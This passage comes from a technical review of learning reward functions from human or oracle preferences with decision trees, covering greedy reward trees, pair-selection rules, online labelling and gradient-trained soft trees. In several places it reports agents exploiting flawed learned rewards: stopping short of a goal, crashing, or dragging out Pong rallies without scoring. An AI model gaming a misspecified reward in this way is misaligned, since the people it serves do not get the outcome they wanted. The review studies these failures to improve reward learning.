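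A negative ratio means that agents using the learned reward earned more true reward than agents using the true reward itself. This can happen because the planner looks only ten steps ahead and tries a limited number of action sequences, so it can miss the best behaviour even with the right reward. Bewley and colleagues suggest that the learned reward may be better "shaped", meaning that it guides the agent more usefully along the way, but they did not test this. A negative ratio doesn't show that the learned reward is more accurate, since the oracle's function defines accuracy here.

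Bewley and colleagues also inspected 500 flights from the best repeat of each combination. Agents with the network reward flew almost indistinguishably from those with the true reward, and agents with zero-one trees came close. On Follow, the zero-one agent made a single banked turn and straightened up, and on Chase it broke the altitude limit in only 8 of the 500 flights. Flights with variance trees had more faults. Some never reached the other jet on Follow, the altitude limit on Chase was imprecise, and the descent on Land came later and was less smooth.

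### Better predictions, worse agents

On Follow and Land, the zero-one trees predicted which side of each comparison was preferred more accurately than the networks, yet the networks produced better agents. Accuracy on the labels is therefore a poor substitute for measuring how well the reward trains an agent. Bewley and colleagues note that predicting the labels and training a good agent are not identical problems, and they credit this point to earlier work by Lindner and co-authors.

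One explanation is that the tree gives the same reward everywhere within a leaf. In Follow, the true reward rises steadily as the aircraft gets closer. If a leaf covers distances from 40 to 70, though, the planner gets no extra reward for moving the aircraft from 65 to 45. The tree can still rank two whole flights correctly if the better one spends more time in higher-reward leaves. A network can reward each small improvement, even if it gets a few more of the recorded comparisons wrong.

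The measurement also favours the trees, because the algorithm chose their splits to minimise this same loss on the same labels, whereas the networks were trained to minimise the negative log-likelihood. The comparisons differed between models too, because each model's agent generated its own trajectories. An agent that consistently flies well produces flights of similar quality, which are harder to rank.

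To compare the models on equal terms, Bewley and colleagues made a separate set of 200 trajectories for each task. They used agents with the true reward but varied the amount of planning, so the trajectories ranged from nearly optimal to barely better than random. They measured how closely each model's step rewards and trajectory rankings agreed with the oracle's. The zero-one trees generally agreed more closely than the variance trees. The networks were sometimes slightly better than the zero-one trees and sometimes no better.

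### Less data and wrong labels

Bewley and colleagues varied the number of comparisons and the number of trajectories separately, repeating each setting five times. Cutting either to a quarter of its original number caused no major drop in performance, and going beyond 1,000 comparisons or 200 trajectories brought little improvement. Labelling 250 comparisons instead of 1,000 would take people a quarter of the effort.

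They also made the oracle less reliable, and performance held up until about 20% of its labels were wrong. These errors came from raising the temperature in the Bradley-Terry model, which makes mistakes most likely when two trajectories have similar returns, so they do little damage to the ranking. A person who misunderstands the task or consistently overlooks one aspect of it could also get 20% of the labels wrong, but those errors would harm the learned reward much more.

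The networks still outperformed the trees in most of these tests, including the one with a recency bias. Their lead tended to shrink as conditions got harder, except in ranking trajectories under noisy labels. Bewley and colleagues conclude that trees are at least as robust as networks and perhaps slightly more so.

### Does the gap depend on the true reward?

The median regrets of the network and the zero-one tree differ by 0.120 on Follow, 0.070 on Chase and 0.036 on Land. Follow's true reward is a linear function of the features, while those of Chase and Land have more terms and include sudden jumps. Bewley and colleagues therefore suggest that the gap between trees and networks narrows as the true reward becomes more complex and less linear.

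This suggestion fits the difficulty trees have with smooth change, but it rests on three tasks that also differ in their goals, how the second jet moves and how episodes end. The 2023 paper presents the trend as a finding in its conclusion, although it says in its results section that further experiments are needed. A proper test would keep the task fixed and change only the oracle's reward.

Some indirect support comes from a different problem, in which people or oracles compare single items instead of trajectories.

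### Fitting a tree directly to comparisons

*Explainable Preference Learning* (Leenders, Quadt and colleagues, 2025) uses trees for preferential Bayesian optimisation, which aims to find someone's favourite option with as few comparisons as possible. The standard model for this is a Gaussian process, a flexible statistical model that is hard to interpret and usually assumes that similar options have similar value. The paper's alternative, DT-PBO, is a single axis-aligned tree.

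Each option has one set of features and falls into one leaf, so there is no need to divide a score among different moments. DT-PBO can also do without scores when it chooses the splits. For each possible split it looks at the comparisons whose winner and loser land on opposite sides. The consistency score is

|winners on the right − winners on the left|

and the algorithm takes the split with the highest score. A high score means that winners mostly fall on the same side.

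*An Interactive Evolutionary Multiobjective Optimization Algorithm Based on Interpretable Active Preference Learning* (2026) applies the same idea to problems with several competing objectives and gives a small example. Three options have values of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8 on the first feature. The option at 0.4 beats both others, and the option at 0.2 beats the one at 0.8. A threshold between 0.4 and 0.8 separates two of the three comparisons, and both winners are on the left, so the score is 2 (or 2/3 as a share of the comparisons). A threshold between 0.2 and 0.4 also separates two comparisons, but their winners are on opposite sides, so the score is 0. The algorithm splits between 0.4 and 0.8 first, sets aside the two comparisons this separates, and uses the remaining one to split 0.2 from 0.4.

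Setting comparisons aside keeps the trees small without pruning. It also discards information about other features, which Leenders and colleagues acknowledge is a problem when there are many features. They tested this on a survey about breast cancer screening, where keeping the separated comparisons gave larger trees and similar accuracy on new choices (60%, against 63% without them). The method is still greedy, and in the example with distance and speed, both features have a consistency score of 0.

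DT-PBO estimates all the leaf values together, using every comparison between different leaves. It gives each value a normal prior centered on zero, then finds the most probable values given the labels under a Thurstone-type model. The prior penalizes extreme values, so they stay finite even if one leaf wins every comparison. The algorithm estimates how uncertain the values are with a Laplace approximation, which is a normal approximation around the solution, and uses this uncertainty to choose the next question.

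Leenders and colleagues compared DT-PBO with two Gaussian-process methods on eight mathematical functions with two to six inputs. An error-free oracle answered 220 comparisons in each of 20 runs. The tree did worse on two smooth functions, about equally well on three others, and better on three functions with more abrupt changes. This resembles the pattern that Bewley and colleagues suspect in the aircraft tasks. DT-PBO took 11 to 17 seconds per run, while the Gaussian-process methods took from a minute and a half to more than an hour. But on smooth functions, DT-PBO fell behind with more than about seven or eight inputs, far fewer than the 30 features of the aircraft tasks.

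The method also worked with human preferences. Leenders and colleagues converted a dataset of people's sushi rankings into comparisons. The tree correctly predicted 88.8% of choices involving sushi that was not in its training data, compared with 89.5% for a Gaussian process.

A revised version of the paper applied the tree to pairs of synthetic patient messages that clinicians had judged for urgency. A language model first turned each message and the patient's health record into eleven readable features. The tree then predicted 69.9% of new comparisons correctly, compared with 65.0% for the language model alone. Removing one feature, the language model's rating of how much action a message required, reduced the tree's accuracy to 52.3%, barely above chance. The tree's rules are easy to follow, but much of the judgement about urgency happens earlier, inside the language model.

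DT-PBO does not apply directly to reward learning in control tasks. A trajectory can have steps on both sides of a threshold, so the consistency score would need a new definition, perhaps based on whether the winner spends more of its time on one side than the loser does. Neither *Explainable Preference Learning* nor *Beyond Kemeny Medians* (2026) covers this case. The latter also builds trees from preference data, but it splits the set of possible rankings rather than a feature space.

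## Growing the tree offline and online

The splits and leaf rewards depend on which trajectories people compare. In the offline setting, the set of trajectories is fixed before labelling starts, so the experimenter can only choose which pairs to show. In the online setting, an agent trains on the current tree while people are still labelling, and its new episodes join the dataset. Each round of labels changes the tree, which changes the agent's behaviour and so the trajectories that people judge next.

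### What a fixed dataset can miss

As an agent improves, it reaches situations that early recordings don't contain. Christiano and colleagues tested the effect by asking an oracle all their questions at the start of training instead of throughout. Their neural network then captured only part of the true reward. In the video game Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but didn't score any, leading to extremely long rallies.

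A fixed dataset can be enough if it is varied. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023) describes an agent that learned to move in an orbit from recordings made for a very different purpose. The paper also reports that on many standard datasets, replacing every true reward with zero or another constant produced agents that were as good or better. When both the reward and the policy are learned from those datasets, an agent's success is therefore no evidence that the reward model is right. Bewley and Lecue avoid this problem by using the recordings only to learn the reward, then training a new agent in the simulator.

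### Choosing pairs by an optimistic score

Labels are expensive, so Bewley and Lecue favour pairs of trajectories that might be very good. They give each trajectory an optimistic score

u = μ + λσ

where μ is the return predicted by the tree, σ is the standard deviation of that prediction, and λ is 2 in all their experiments. A trajectory with a predicted return of 5 and a standard deviation of 2 scores 9, which puts it ahead of one with a return of 6 and a standard deviation of 1, which scores 8.

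To calculate the standard deviation, the algorithm multiplies each leaf's variance by the square of the number of steps the trajectory spends there, sums the results and takes the square root. The number of steps is squared because all steps in a leaf share one uncertain reward, so their errors add up instead of cancelling out. If every leaf has a standard deviation of 0.24, ten steps in one leaf give 2.4, while five steps in each of two leaves give 1.7.

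The algorithm weights each pair of trajectories it may still use by the sum of their optimistic scores, minus the lowest such sum among those pairs. It then draws a pair at random, with probability proportional to its weight. Suppose three trajectories score 9, 8 and 5, and all three pairs are available. The pairs total 17, 14 and 13, so their weights are 4, 1 and 0. The algorithm picks the two most promising trajectories 80% of the time and never picks the weakest pair.

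Bewley and Lecue give several reasons for optimism in choosing which trajectories to label. Another label is likely to help most when a trajectory's return is uncertain. If the tree overrates a trajectory, the high score puts it before a person who can correct the mistake. Labels also concentrate on the difference between good and very good behaviour, so the agent is still rewarded for improving once it is mediocre.

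A weakness of the score is that it takes the tree's splits as given. A leaf filled by a single trajectory, like the corridor in the earlier example, adds nothing to σ. Its reward may still be high enough to prompt questions, but the algorithm can only ask about trajectories that exist, and a fixed dataset may contain none that would expose the error.

The experiments don't compare this rule with random choice, so its benefit is unknown. In the 2022 aircraft study, Bewley and colleagues returned to random pairs and found them satisfactory, though they suspect this hurt the result in the Chase task. The ideal distance from the other jet in that task is 20, but the lowest distance threshold in their best tree was 43.3. They suggest that better-chosen pairs might have led the tree to distinguish between distances below that threshold.

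### Labelling a growing dataset evenly

In the online setting, asking the same number of questions after every episode gives early trajectories too many labels. At the start there are only a few pairs to ask about, and those pairs remain available for the rest of the run. If the algorithm draws pairs uniformly, the expected number of labels for a pair is proportional to

n / (m − 1) − 1

where n is the final number of trajectories and m is the position of the later trajectory in the pair. With 200 trajectories, this is 19 if the later one is the 11th, but only 1 if it is the 101st. The tree would learn mainly from comparisons among the agent's first attempts, which are usually its worst.

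Bewley and Lecue correct this by collecting labels in batches of increasing size. They ask for a batch after every f new trajectories, and each pair in it must include at least one of those f. Every pair is therefore available in exactly one batch. The number of labels in batch b is

k × (f²(2b − 1) − f) / (n(n − 1))

rounded to a whole number, where k is the total number of labels.

With 600 labels, 200 trajectories and a batch after every 10 trajectories, the first batch has 45 possible pairs. The last has 1,945, because the 10 new trajectories form 1,900 pairs with the 190 older ones and 45 among themselves. The formula sets the number of labels in each batch at about 3% of the possible pairs, which is 1 label in the first batch and 59 in the last. Each batch gets about 3 more labels than the one before. The optimistic score then determines which pairs within a batch are most likely to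 be chosen.

With equal coverage, the first 50 trajectories receive only about 35 labels in total, so the agent starts training on trees based on very little evidence. Equal coverage also requires the experimenter to decide in advance how many trajectories there will be.

The 2022 method has a simpler schedule. Bewley and colleagues compare each new trajectory with about five earlier ones, so every trajectory gets some labels. Early pairs are still overrepresented, because the 11th trajectory is compared with about half of its ten predecessors, while the 101st is compared with about one in twenty.

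### Four tasks, with oracles and people

Bewley and Lecue tried both settings on four simulated tasks. They used 600 to 620 labels for each tree, which they estimate at about an hour of human time.

| Task | What the agent has to do | Trajectories offline | Trajectories online |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | Swing a pole upright and keep it there | 200 | 100 |
| LunarLander | Land a craft gently on a pad | 200 | 100 |
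| FoodLava | Get past two walls to a "food" corner and stay out of a "lava" strip | 400 | 100 |
| RoboCar | Drive around four obstacles to a goal whose position varies | 1,000 | 200 |

The offline trajectories came from a pilot agent that learned each task from its true reward, and they include its early failures as well as its later successes. Bewley and Lecue call this arrangement somewhat contrived, since anyone who had the true reward would not need to learn one. They suggest instead using agents that seek varied behaviour without any reward.

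The next table shows how well agents trained on the learned trees eventually did, measured by the true reward.

| Task | Offline, oracle | Offline, 62 people | Online, oracle | Online, one person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | Matched the pilot | Slightly below the offline oracle result | Slightly above the offline oracle result | Not tried |
| LunarLander | Slightly below the pilot | Slightly below the offline oracle result | Slightly below the offline oracle result | Failed, then nearly matched the pilot |
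| FoodLava | Slightly below the pilot | Failed | Slightly above the offline oracle result | Failed, then nearly matched the pilot |
| RoboCar | Matched the pilot | Failed | Slightly below the offline oracle result | Not tried |

With an oracle, the method worked on all four tasks, both offline and online. But the offline results rest on less evidence than they seem to, because Bewley and Lecue trained all five agents for each task with the same tree. The spread between those agents therefore reflects only variation in their training. In the online runs, each of the five agents built its own tree.

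The offline human labels came from a week-long internet survey. The 62 participants ranged from specialists in reinforcement learning to people with no technical background. Each rated ten pairs of videos per task without being told the true reward functions. In Pendulum, the ratings generally agreed with the true reward at every level of expertise. Participants also ranked the tasks by how hard they were to judge, and the method succeeded on the two they found easier.

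### What went wrong offline

In FoodLava, the agent trained on the survey labels crossed most of the maze but stopped short of the food. One leaf with a high reward covered the entire upper third of the maze, so the agent had no incentive to go further. Bewley and Lecue attribute this to causal confusion. Most pilot trajectories that reached the upper third also went on to the food, and because the method shares credit evenly over time, it did not identify the last part of the journey as important. In RoboCar, the tree likewise rewarded behaviour that had merely coincided with success.

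The dataset can't be the whole explanation, because oracle labels for the same trajectories produced useful trees. The oracle's FoodLava tree had a milder version of the same fault. Its high-reward leaf extended too far down, and some agents stopped just below the food.

People and the oracle also compared different pairs. With the oracle, the algorithm updated the tree after every 60 labels and used it to choose further pairs. The survey software could not do this, so participants saw random pairs and the algorithm built a single tree at the end. Bewley and Lecue think regular updates would probably have improved the human results. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of human judgement from the effect of choosing pairs at random.

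RoboCar also had 1,000 recorded trajectories, far more than its 620 comparisons could cover. Each new pair has to include a trajectory that already has a label, so the comparisons could include at most 621 trajectories. At least 379 therefore had no influence on the leaf rewards.

### Fixing the reward too early

Learning online can correct causal confusion, but only while someone is still labelling. An agent that exploits a wrong reward produces trajectories that show the error. If the agent stops below the food, a person can prefer a trajectory that reaches the food, and the next tree can lower the reward for stopping.

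Bewley and Lecue tested online learning on FoodLava and LunarLander, with one of themselves as the only participant. In the first runs, they fixed the reward after 100 trajectories and let the agent continue training. Its return under the learned reward quickly became high, but its true return gradually fell. In FoodLava, the best leaf surrounded the food but was too large, so the agent sometimes stopped outside the food. In LunarLander, the tree rewarded being close to the ground at any speed, and the agent crashed.

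They then repeated both runs with the same number of labels but spread them over more of the training, and fixed the reward after 300 trajectories in FoodLava and 190 in LunarLander. This time the best FoodLava leaf stayed within the food region. The LunarLander tree rewarded slow descent and penalised falling faster than 0.55, so the agent learned to slow down before landing. Both agents nearly matched the pilot, and their true return did not fall.

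The batch formula may explain why the extra time helped. With 100 trajectories, the final batch contains 115 of the 600 labels, almost a fifth. The algorithm then updates the tree one last time, and nobody judges the resulting behaviour. With 300 trajectories, the final batch has only 39 labels, so the person has already seen how the agent behaves under a tree built from most of the labels.

There is little evidence that this fix works. Each task had one run before the change and one after, and by the second run the participant had already seen what went wrong. The second runs also left less time for a decline to appear. After the reward was final, the agent trained for 100 episodes in FoodLava, compared with 300 in the first run, and for 10 in LunarLander, compared with 100.

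None of the trees learned from human labels, offline or online, contained a split on an action, so their rewards depended only on the state. Bewley and Lecue are wary of generalising from this, though it fits other research suggesting that human teaching focuses on states. The choice of tasks may also have contributed, since the true reward in FoodLava depends only on position, and in Pendulum the action has a weight of just 0.001.

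### Refining a tree or growing a new one

In the 2021 method, each round of growth and pruning starts from the existing tree, so each tree differs from the last only by traceable splits and mergers.

Bewley and Lecue show how the tree changed after each of ten batches in a randomly chosen FoodLava run with online oracle labels. In the fourth batch, the algorithm merged four leaves into one. Between the eighth and tenth, it split a leaf, merged the two halves, and split the leaf again at a different threshold. This produced the highest-reward leaf in the final tree, which covered horizontal positions from 7.95 and vertical positions from 8.06. The true food region starts at 8 in both directions.

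The maze measures 10 by 10, so this leaf covers 97% of the food region and extends only 0.05 beyond the region's left edge. The 2021 method takes its thresholds from recorded values, so the leaf could match the boundary exactly only if a labelled trajectory contained the value 8.

Another leaf lasted from the second batch to the end with its boundaries unchanged, so Bewley and Lecue could plot its reward rising slightly and its variance shrinking as labels arrived. They could also follow the agent's response. When the reward became final at episode 100, the agent was spending about as much time in one other leaf as in the food leaf, but by about episode 250 the food leaf dominated.

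Refinement tends to preserve early mistakes. Pruning undoes the newest splits first, so the algorithm can remove a bad split at the root only by removing every later split as well. The root split also has the least evidence behind it, since with 600 labels and 200 trajectories the first batch contains a single comparison.

Bewley and colleagues found that this locked the method into poor early solutions. In 2022 they began to discard the tree at every update and grow a new one from a single leaf, using all the labels collected so far. The root can then change as soon as a different one fits the labels better. The rules still tend to stabilise, because each update changes the data less than the one before. By the end of an aircraft run, a new trajectory adds about 5 labels to nearly 1,000.

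Regrowing the tree makes changes harder to follow. A leaf in the new tree has no formal link to any leaf in the old one, even if their boundaries look alike, so there is no history of splits and mergers. An engineer can still trace each leaf's reward to the trajectories and labels behind it, but has to compare the two whole trees to find out what an update changed, for example by running the same trajectories through both.

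The split criterion also affects how the number of leaves changes over time. In the aircraft tasks, where every update started from one leaf, Bewley and colleagues found that variance trees grew quickly at first and then levelled off or shrank. Trees that used the zero-one criterion grew more gradually, which suggests that they are less prone to overfitting when there are few labels.

### The cost of waiting for the agent

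Online learning keeps a person waiting while the agent trains, so the nine hours that soft actor-critic needed on the Follow task matter. Bewley and colleagues first gave soft actor-critic the same 200 episodes as the planning agent, PETS, but these were too few, and a higher learning rate made it unstable. In the longest runs, of about 50,000 episodes, only one episode in 250 entered the preference dataset, so the extra episodes trained the agent without adding comparisons.

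Soft actor-critic is model-free, meaning it learns which actions lead to high reward without predicting what will happen next. When the tree changes, much of what it has learned goes out of date. PETS models the aircraft's movement separately from the reward. A new tree doesn't change how the aircraft flies, so PETS can keep the same model and plan with the new rewards.

The count of 200 episodes excludes the data used to train that movement model. Bewley and colleagues trained it on 100,000 random transitions, equal to 5,000 episodes of Follow. Nobody has to label these transitions or wait for them during a session, so the method still saves human time. But it depends on a model trained on random flying also predicting skilled flying well. It worked in this simulator, and they attribute that to the simulator's particular dynamics. In tasks where random actions never reach the important situations,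 the agent would have to keep improving its movement model while the reward was also changing.

### How newer methods choose questions

Few interactive optimisation methods use active learning, which means choosing questions according to what the model is uncertain about. *An Interactive Evolutionary Multiobjective Optimization Algorithm Based on Interpretable Active Preference Learning*, from October 2026, lists 21 algorithms that learn from people's judgements. Only three use active learning, and the paper rates none of them as highly interpretable. Its own algorithm combines active learning with a single readable tree.

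*DT-PBO* (2025), the revised version of *Explainable Preference Learning*, combines the tree with a rule called qEUBO (expected utility of the best option), which picks the pair whose better member has the highest expected value. Suppose the best leaf has an estimated value of 1. If a rival has an estimated value of 0.9 and the standard deviation of the difference is 0.1, the better of the two has an expected value of 1.01. If a second rival has an estimated value of only 0.6 but the standard deviation of the difference is 1, that expected value is 1.23, so qEUBO selects the second rival for comparison. Like the optimistic score, qEUBO favours options that are either good or uncertain enough that they might be.

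qEUBO never selects two options in the same leaf for comparison, because they have the same estimated value and comparing them appears to offer no gain. But the algorithm needs these comparisons to split the leaf. The October 2026 method therefore adds a bonus for pairs within the best leaf, based on how much an answer is likely to change the consistency score of the leaf's best split. Tests with noisy artificial decision-makers showed that this bonus should have less weight when answers are less reliable.

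Each run used between 8 and 20 questions, depending on the number of objectives. With three or more objectives, the algorithm usually found a better single solution than a rival based on a Gaussian process, although its final set of solutions was often worse on average. All the answers came from artificial decision-makers. The methods also differed in many ways besides their questions, so the results don't show how much the choice of questions contributed.

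Finding one favourite is also easier than learning a reward function, which has to guide an agent through mediocre states on its way to good ones. Another approach is to choose the question whose answer should reveal the most about the whole reward function. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) does this for the weights of a robot's reward, and *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) does it for neural networks. The ideal question is one for which plausible reward functions predict different answers with high confidence. Asking it provides no information if they all predict the same answer, or if each rates the two trajectories equally.

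Applying this to reward trees would require a range of plausible trees that differ in their splits as well as their leaf rewards. *DT-PBO* acknowledges that it accounts only for uncertainty in the leaf values and treats the splits as certain. The 2021 optimistic score has the same limitation.

Online learning also lets the agent seek out informative behaviour, so the algorithm doesn't have to choose only among existing trajectories. *UBP2* (Nabail, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) uses a planning agent that favours actions with a high predicted reward or uncertain consequences. It then selects pairs for comparison that combine high predicted reward with uncertainty. It measures uncertainty by how much the predictions of several neural networks differ, and it learns the movement model and the reward together from scratch. On simulated robot-arm tasks with oracle labels, it needed less experience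 on average than model-free methods or planners without the uncertainty bonus.

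## Soft trees trained by gradient descent

Kalra and Brown choose the size of the tree first, then adjust all its tests and leaf rewards together by gradient descent on the preference labels, whereas greedy growth fixes each test before adding the next. Frosst and Hinton designed the original soft tree to make image classifications easier to explain. Every node in it works directly on the input, while each layer of a neural network works on features computed by the previous layer, and these features soon lose any obvious meaning.

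### Routing by probability

Node i has a list of weights wᵢ, one for each input value, and an offset bᵢ. It sends input x to the left with probability

pᵢ(x) = σ(s(wᵢ·x + bᵢ))

and to the right otherwise. Here wᵢ·x is the weighted sum of the inputs, and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) is the sigmoid, which turns any number into a probability. The sharpness s sets how quickly the probability changes near the boundary, where an input has an even chance of going either way.

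The altitude test from the earlier example becomes σ(s(50 − altitude)). With s = 0.2, an aircraft at altitude 45 goes to the leaf "low" with probability 0.73. Moving the threshold from 50 to 49 lowers this to 0.69, whereas a hard test would give 1 both times. Gradient descent can use this small difference. With s = 2, the two probabilities are 0.99995 and 0.9997, so the tree behaves almost like a hard one but provides very little gradient at that altitude.

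Doubling a node's weights and offset has the same effect as doubling s, so training can sharpen a tree even if s stays fixed. Some methods also raise s on a schedule. *Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Element-level Bridge Life-cycle Optimization* (2026) does this for a tree that plans bridge maintenance, then converts it to a hard oblique tree.

The probability of reaching a leaf is the product of the probabilities along its path. Suppose a tree of depth 2 has leaf rewards of 0, 1, 2 and 3. For a particular input, the probability of going left is 0.6 at the root, 0.9 at the root's left child and 0.8 at its right child.

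| Path | Probability of the leaf | Leaf reward | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left, left | 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 | 0 | 0 |
| Left, right | 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 | 1 | 0.06 |
| Right, left | 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 | 2 | 0.64 |
| Right, right | 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08 | 3 | 0.24 |

The soft reward is the sum of the contributions, 0.94. No leaf has this value, and the most likely leaf has a reward of 0.

For Atari video games, the input is a stack of four frames of 84 by 84 pixels, or 28,224 numbers. Kalra and Brown give each node a convolution, which slides a 7-by-7 filter across the frames and computes how strongly each patch matches it. A leaky ReLU then shrinks the negative values, and the weighted sum and sigmoid follow as before. Each node is therefore a small neural network and no longer a simple oblique split of the pixels. On images of handwritten digits, Kalra and Brown found nodes with and without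 the convolution about equally readable, and they recommend the convolution for larger images.

### How one label changes the whole tree

Kalra and Brown minimise the negative log-likelihood of the Bradley-Terry model, with a temperature of 1. The 2022 greedy method applies the same loss to trajectory scores before it builds a tree. In Kalra and Brown's method, each return is a sum of soft rewards, so the loss depends on every test and leaf in the tree.

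If the model gives a label probability P, raising the preferred trajectory's return lowers the loss at a rate of 1 − P, and raising the rejected trajectory's return increases it at the same rate. A label to which the tree already gives 99% probability therefore has little influence on training, while a badly predicted one has a lot.

The chain rule of calculus then gives each parameter's share of this influence. For the example input, small changes in the parameters affect the reward as follows.

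| What increases | Change in reward per unit of increase |
|---|---|
| Root's probability of going left | −2.1 |
| Left child's probability of going left | −0.6 |
| Right child's probability of going left | −0.4 |
| The four leaf rewards | 0.54, 0.06, 0.32, 0.08 |

The figure for the root is the difference between the average rewards of its left half (0.1) and right half (2.2). If this input comes from the preferred trajectory, it pushes all three nodes towards the right and all four leaf rewards upwards. If it comes from the rejected trajectory, it pushes them all the other way. The actual update adds up these pushes over all the steps of both trajectories.

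Gradient training replaces the greedy method's equal sharing of credit. In the earlier corridor example, averaging gave the corridor the highest reward. If the tests are hard and fixed, a label preferring trajectory A to B changes each leaf's reward in proportion to the number of steps A spends there minus the number B spends there. This difference is 6 for "goal", 2 for the corridor and −8 for "elsewhere", so the reward for "goal" rises most. The corridor's reward also rises when it shouldn't, so gradient training reduces this form of causal confusion but doesn't remove it.

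### Two kinds of leaf

Kalra and Brown tried two ways of representing a leaf's reward. A multi-class leaf selects from values that the experimenter lists in advance, such as 0, 1, 2 and 3. It assigns each value a probability, and its soft reward is the average of the values weighted by those probabilities. An interpolation leaf needs only a minimum and a maximum, and learns a point between them. Both kinds keep rewards within fixed limits, so the rewards can't grow without bound when the labels contain no errors.

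One experiment compared interpolation leaves with multi-class leaves on a 5 by 5 grid, where each cell shows a handwritten digit from 0 to 3 that is its true reward. The preference labels were synthetic, and the trees had three nodes and four leaves. With interpolation leaves, the tree learned a separate leaf for each digit, with rewards close to the true ones. With multi-class leaves, the most likely value was 0 in two leaves and 3 in the other two, and all three nodes responded to almost the same visual feature. Agents trained on the soft reward achieved 98% of the optimal return with interpolation leaves and 72% with multi-class leaves.

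The formula suggests one reason. A multi-class leaf stores a score for each listed value and turns the scores into probabilities. When a label pushes the leaf's average reward up, the score for value rⱼ changes in proportion to

Qⱼ(rⱼ − r̄)

where Qⱼ is the current probability of that value and r̄ is the leaf's average. If all four values start with a probability of 0.25, the average is 1.5 and the pushes on 0, 1, 2 and 3 are −0.375, −0.125, 0.125 and 0.375. The value 3 gains three times as much as 2, even if the leaf ought to settle at 2. Under plain gradient descent from this start, any leaf with an average above 1.5 has 3 as its most likely value, and any leaf below 1.5 has 0. Kalra and Brown used the Adam optimiser, which rescales each parameter's steps, so this can be only part of the explanation.

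The loss also does not discourage such mixtures, because a leaf that assigns all its probability to a reward of 2 has the same soft reward as one that assigns two-thirds to 3 and one-third to 0. In Frosst and Hinton's classifier, by contrast, the loss compares each leaf separately with the image's correct label. Preference labels do not provide a correct reward for a single state, so they do not allow this comparison.

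Weaker labels don't have to make a tree unreadable, though. Kalra and Brown also trained a tree directly on the digits' true values and found its nodes no clearer than those of the interpolation tree trained on preferences.

### Leaves that no input reached

In the Atari experiments, Kalra and Brown trained trees with interpolation leaves on an offline preference dataset published in 2019. When they looked at which game states each node sent left and right, they found that some leaves received none. In the tree for Breakout, where the player knocks out bricks with a ball, both lower nodes sent every state left, so only two of the four leaves were used. In the tree for the shooting game Beam Rider, one leaf was unused.

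Frosst and Hinton had encountered the same problem in classification. A node's gradient is proportional to p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 0.5 but only 0.0099 when p is 0.99. A node that sends nearly every input one way therefore almost stops learning. So does the leaf on the other side, because its gradient is proportional to the probability of reaching it.

Unused leaves can also occur in hard trees. Panda and colleagues describe how this happens in regression trees that use a smooth approximation only for the gradient. Each input updates only one leaf. Moving the input to another leaf, which has not been trained on it, raises the loss at first, so the input tends to stay where it is. To counter this, they train several leaves per input and gradually reduce the number to one.

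Kalra and Brown instead adopted Frosst and Hinton's balance penalty. For each node, they calculate the average share of inputs that go left:

αᵢ = Σ Pᵢ(x)pᵢ(x) / Σ Pᵢ(x)

Both sums run over the inputs, and Pᵢ(x) is the probability that input x reaches node i. The penalty added to the loss is

C = −λ Σ [½ log αᵢ + ½ log(1 − αᵢ)]

where the sum runs over the nodes and λ sets the strength. Leaving λ aside, a node contributes 0.69 if it divides its inputs evenly, 1.20 if it sends 90% one way, and 2.31 if it sends 99% one way.

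The penalty can help a stuck node because its gradient doesn't vanish at the extremes. If a node sends every input left with the same probability p, the penalty's gradient is proportional to p − 0.5, so it is strongest where the gradient from the labels is weakest. But the penalty constrains only the average probability, so a node that sends every input left with probability 0.5 satisfies it without distinguishing between inputs. Only the preference labels train the node to separate them.

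The penalty is also based on the assumption that a good test divides the data roughly in half. Frosst and Hinton warn that this assumption becomes less plausible further down the tree, where a node may handle only two classes in unequal proportions. They therefore halve the penalty at each level, and Kalra and Brown do the same.

For rewards, the assumption can fail even at the root, because the most important events may be rare. Bewley and colleagues report that in the aircraft task Chase, only 30 of about 4,000 recorded steps fell in the leaf for flying below the altitude limit. A root test that isolated those steps would incur a penalty of 2.45, compared with 0.69 for an even split. Unless λ is small, the penalty would discourage the most safety-critical test in the task.

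With the penalty, the average score of agents trained on the soft reward rose from 20.2 to 83.5 in Breakout but fell from 237.2 to 39.9 in Beam Rider. Scores varied widely among the ten runs in each case. Kalra and Brown also tried the penalty on the multi-class digit tree, hoping that its leaves would specialise, but the picture of what each node responded to broke up into scattered pixels. Calculating the penalty's averages over longer trajectories helped a little, but the nodes were still harder to read than without the penalty.

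### A fixed depth and a fixed dataset

A full tree of depth d has 2ᵈ − 1 internal nodes and 2ᵈ leaves, and the experimenter must choose d before training. Kalra and Brown used depth 2 for the digits 0 to 3 and depth 4, with 15 internal nodes and 16 leaves, for the digits 0 to 9. The greedy method instead grows and prunes its trees according to the labels, so one branch can be much deeper than another.

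Training all the nodes together avoids committing to a poor first split, but it can be unstable because a small change near the root alters which inputs reach every node below. In *Interpretable reinforcement learning for heat pump control through asymmetric differentiable decision trees* (2025), Van Puyvelde, Zareh and Develder address this by training a soft tree one node at a time. They keep the upper nodes fixed and extend the branch whose output differs most from that of a neural network that already controls the heat pump. Given enough nodes, these uneven trees matched the network's performance more closely than full trees of the same size. The method can't be applied directly to preferences because it needs a known target for each input.

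Kalra and Brown also fixed the data in advance. For CartPole, a task in which a cart has to balance a pole, they collected trajectories from a random policy and trained the tree on 2,000 pairs of 20-step clips, labelled by an oracle. They then trained an agent on the finished reward without collecting comparisons of the agent's own behaviour, so their experiments don't test whether further labels could correct a mistake that the agent had begun to exploit. The tree could be trained further on new labels, since gradient descent can continue from the current tree, as it can for a neural network.

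### Hand-made features or unreadable tests

Kalra and Brown are right that axis-aligned reward trees are complicated to fit. Bewley and colleagues' method has four stages with different objectives, whereas a soft tree has a single loss, which ordinary neural-network software can minimise.

Engineers designed the 30 flight features by hand, but they designed one set for all three tasks, and the algorithm chose which feature to test at each node. Kalra and Brown's objection to hand-made features is partly right, but they overstate the manual work when they describe features crafted for every decision node.

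They also object that axis-aligned trees don't scale to images, and this objection is strong. If each pixel has 256 brightness levels, an Atari input allows up to 7 million possible splits for a single leaf, compared with about 120,000 for a whole tree in the aircraft tasks. Even if the search were fast enough, a split on one pixel would explain almost nothing.

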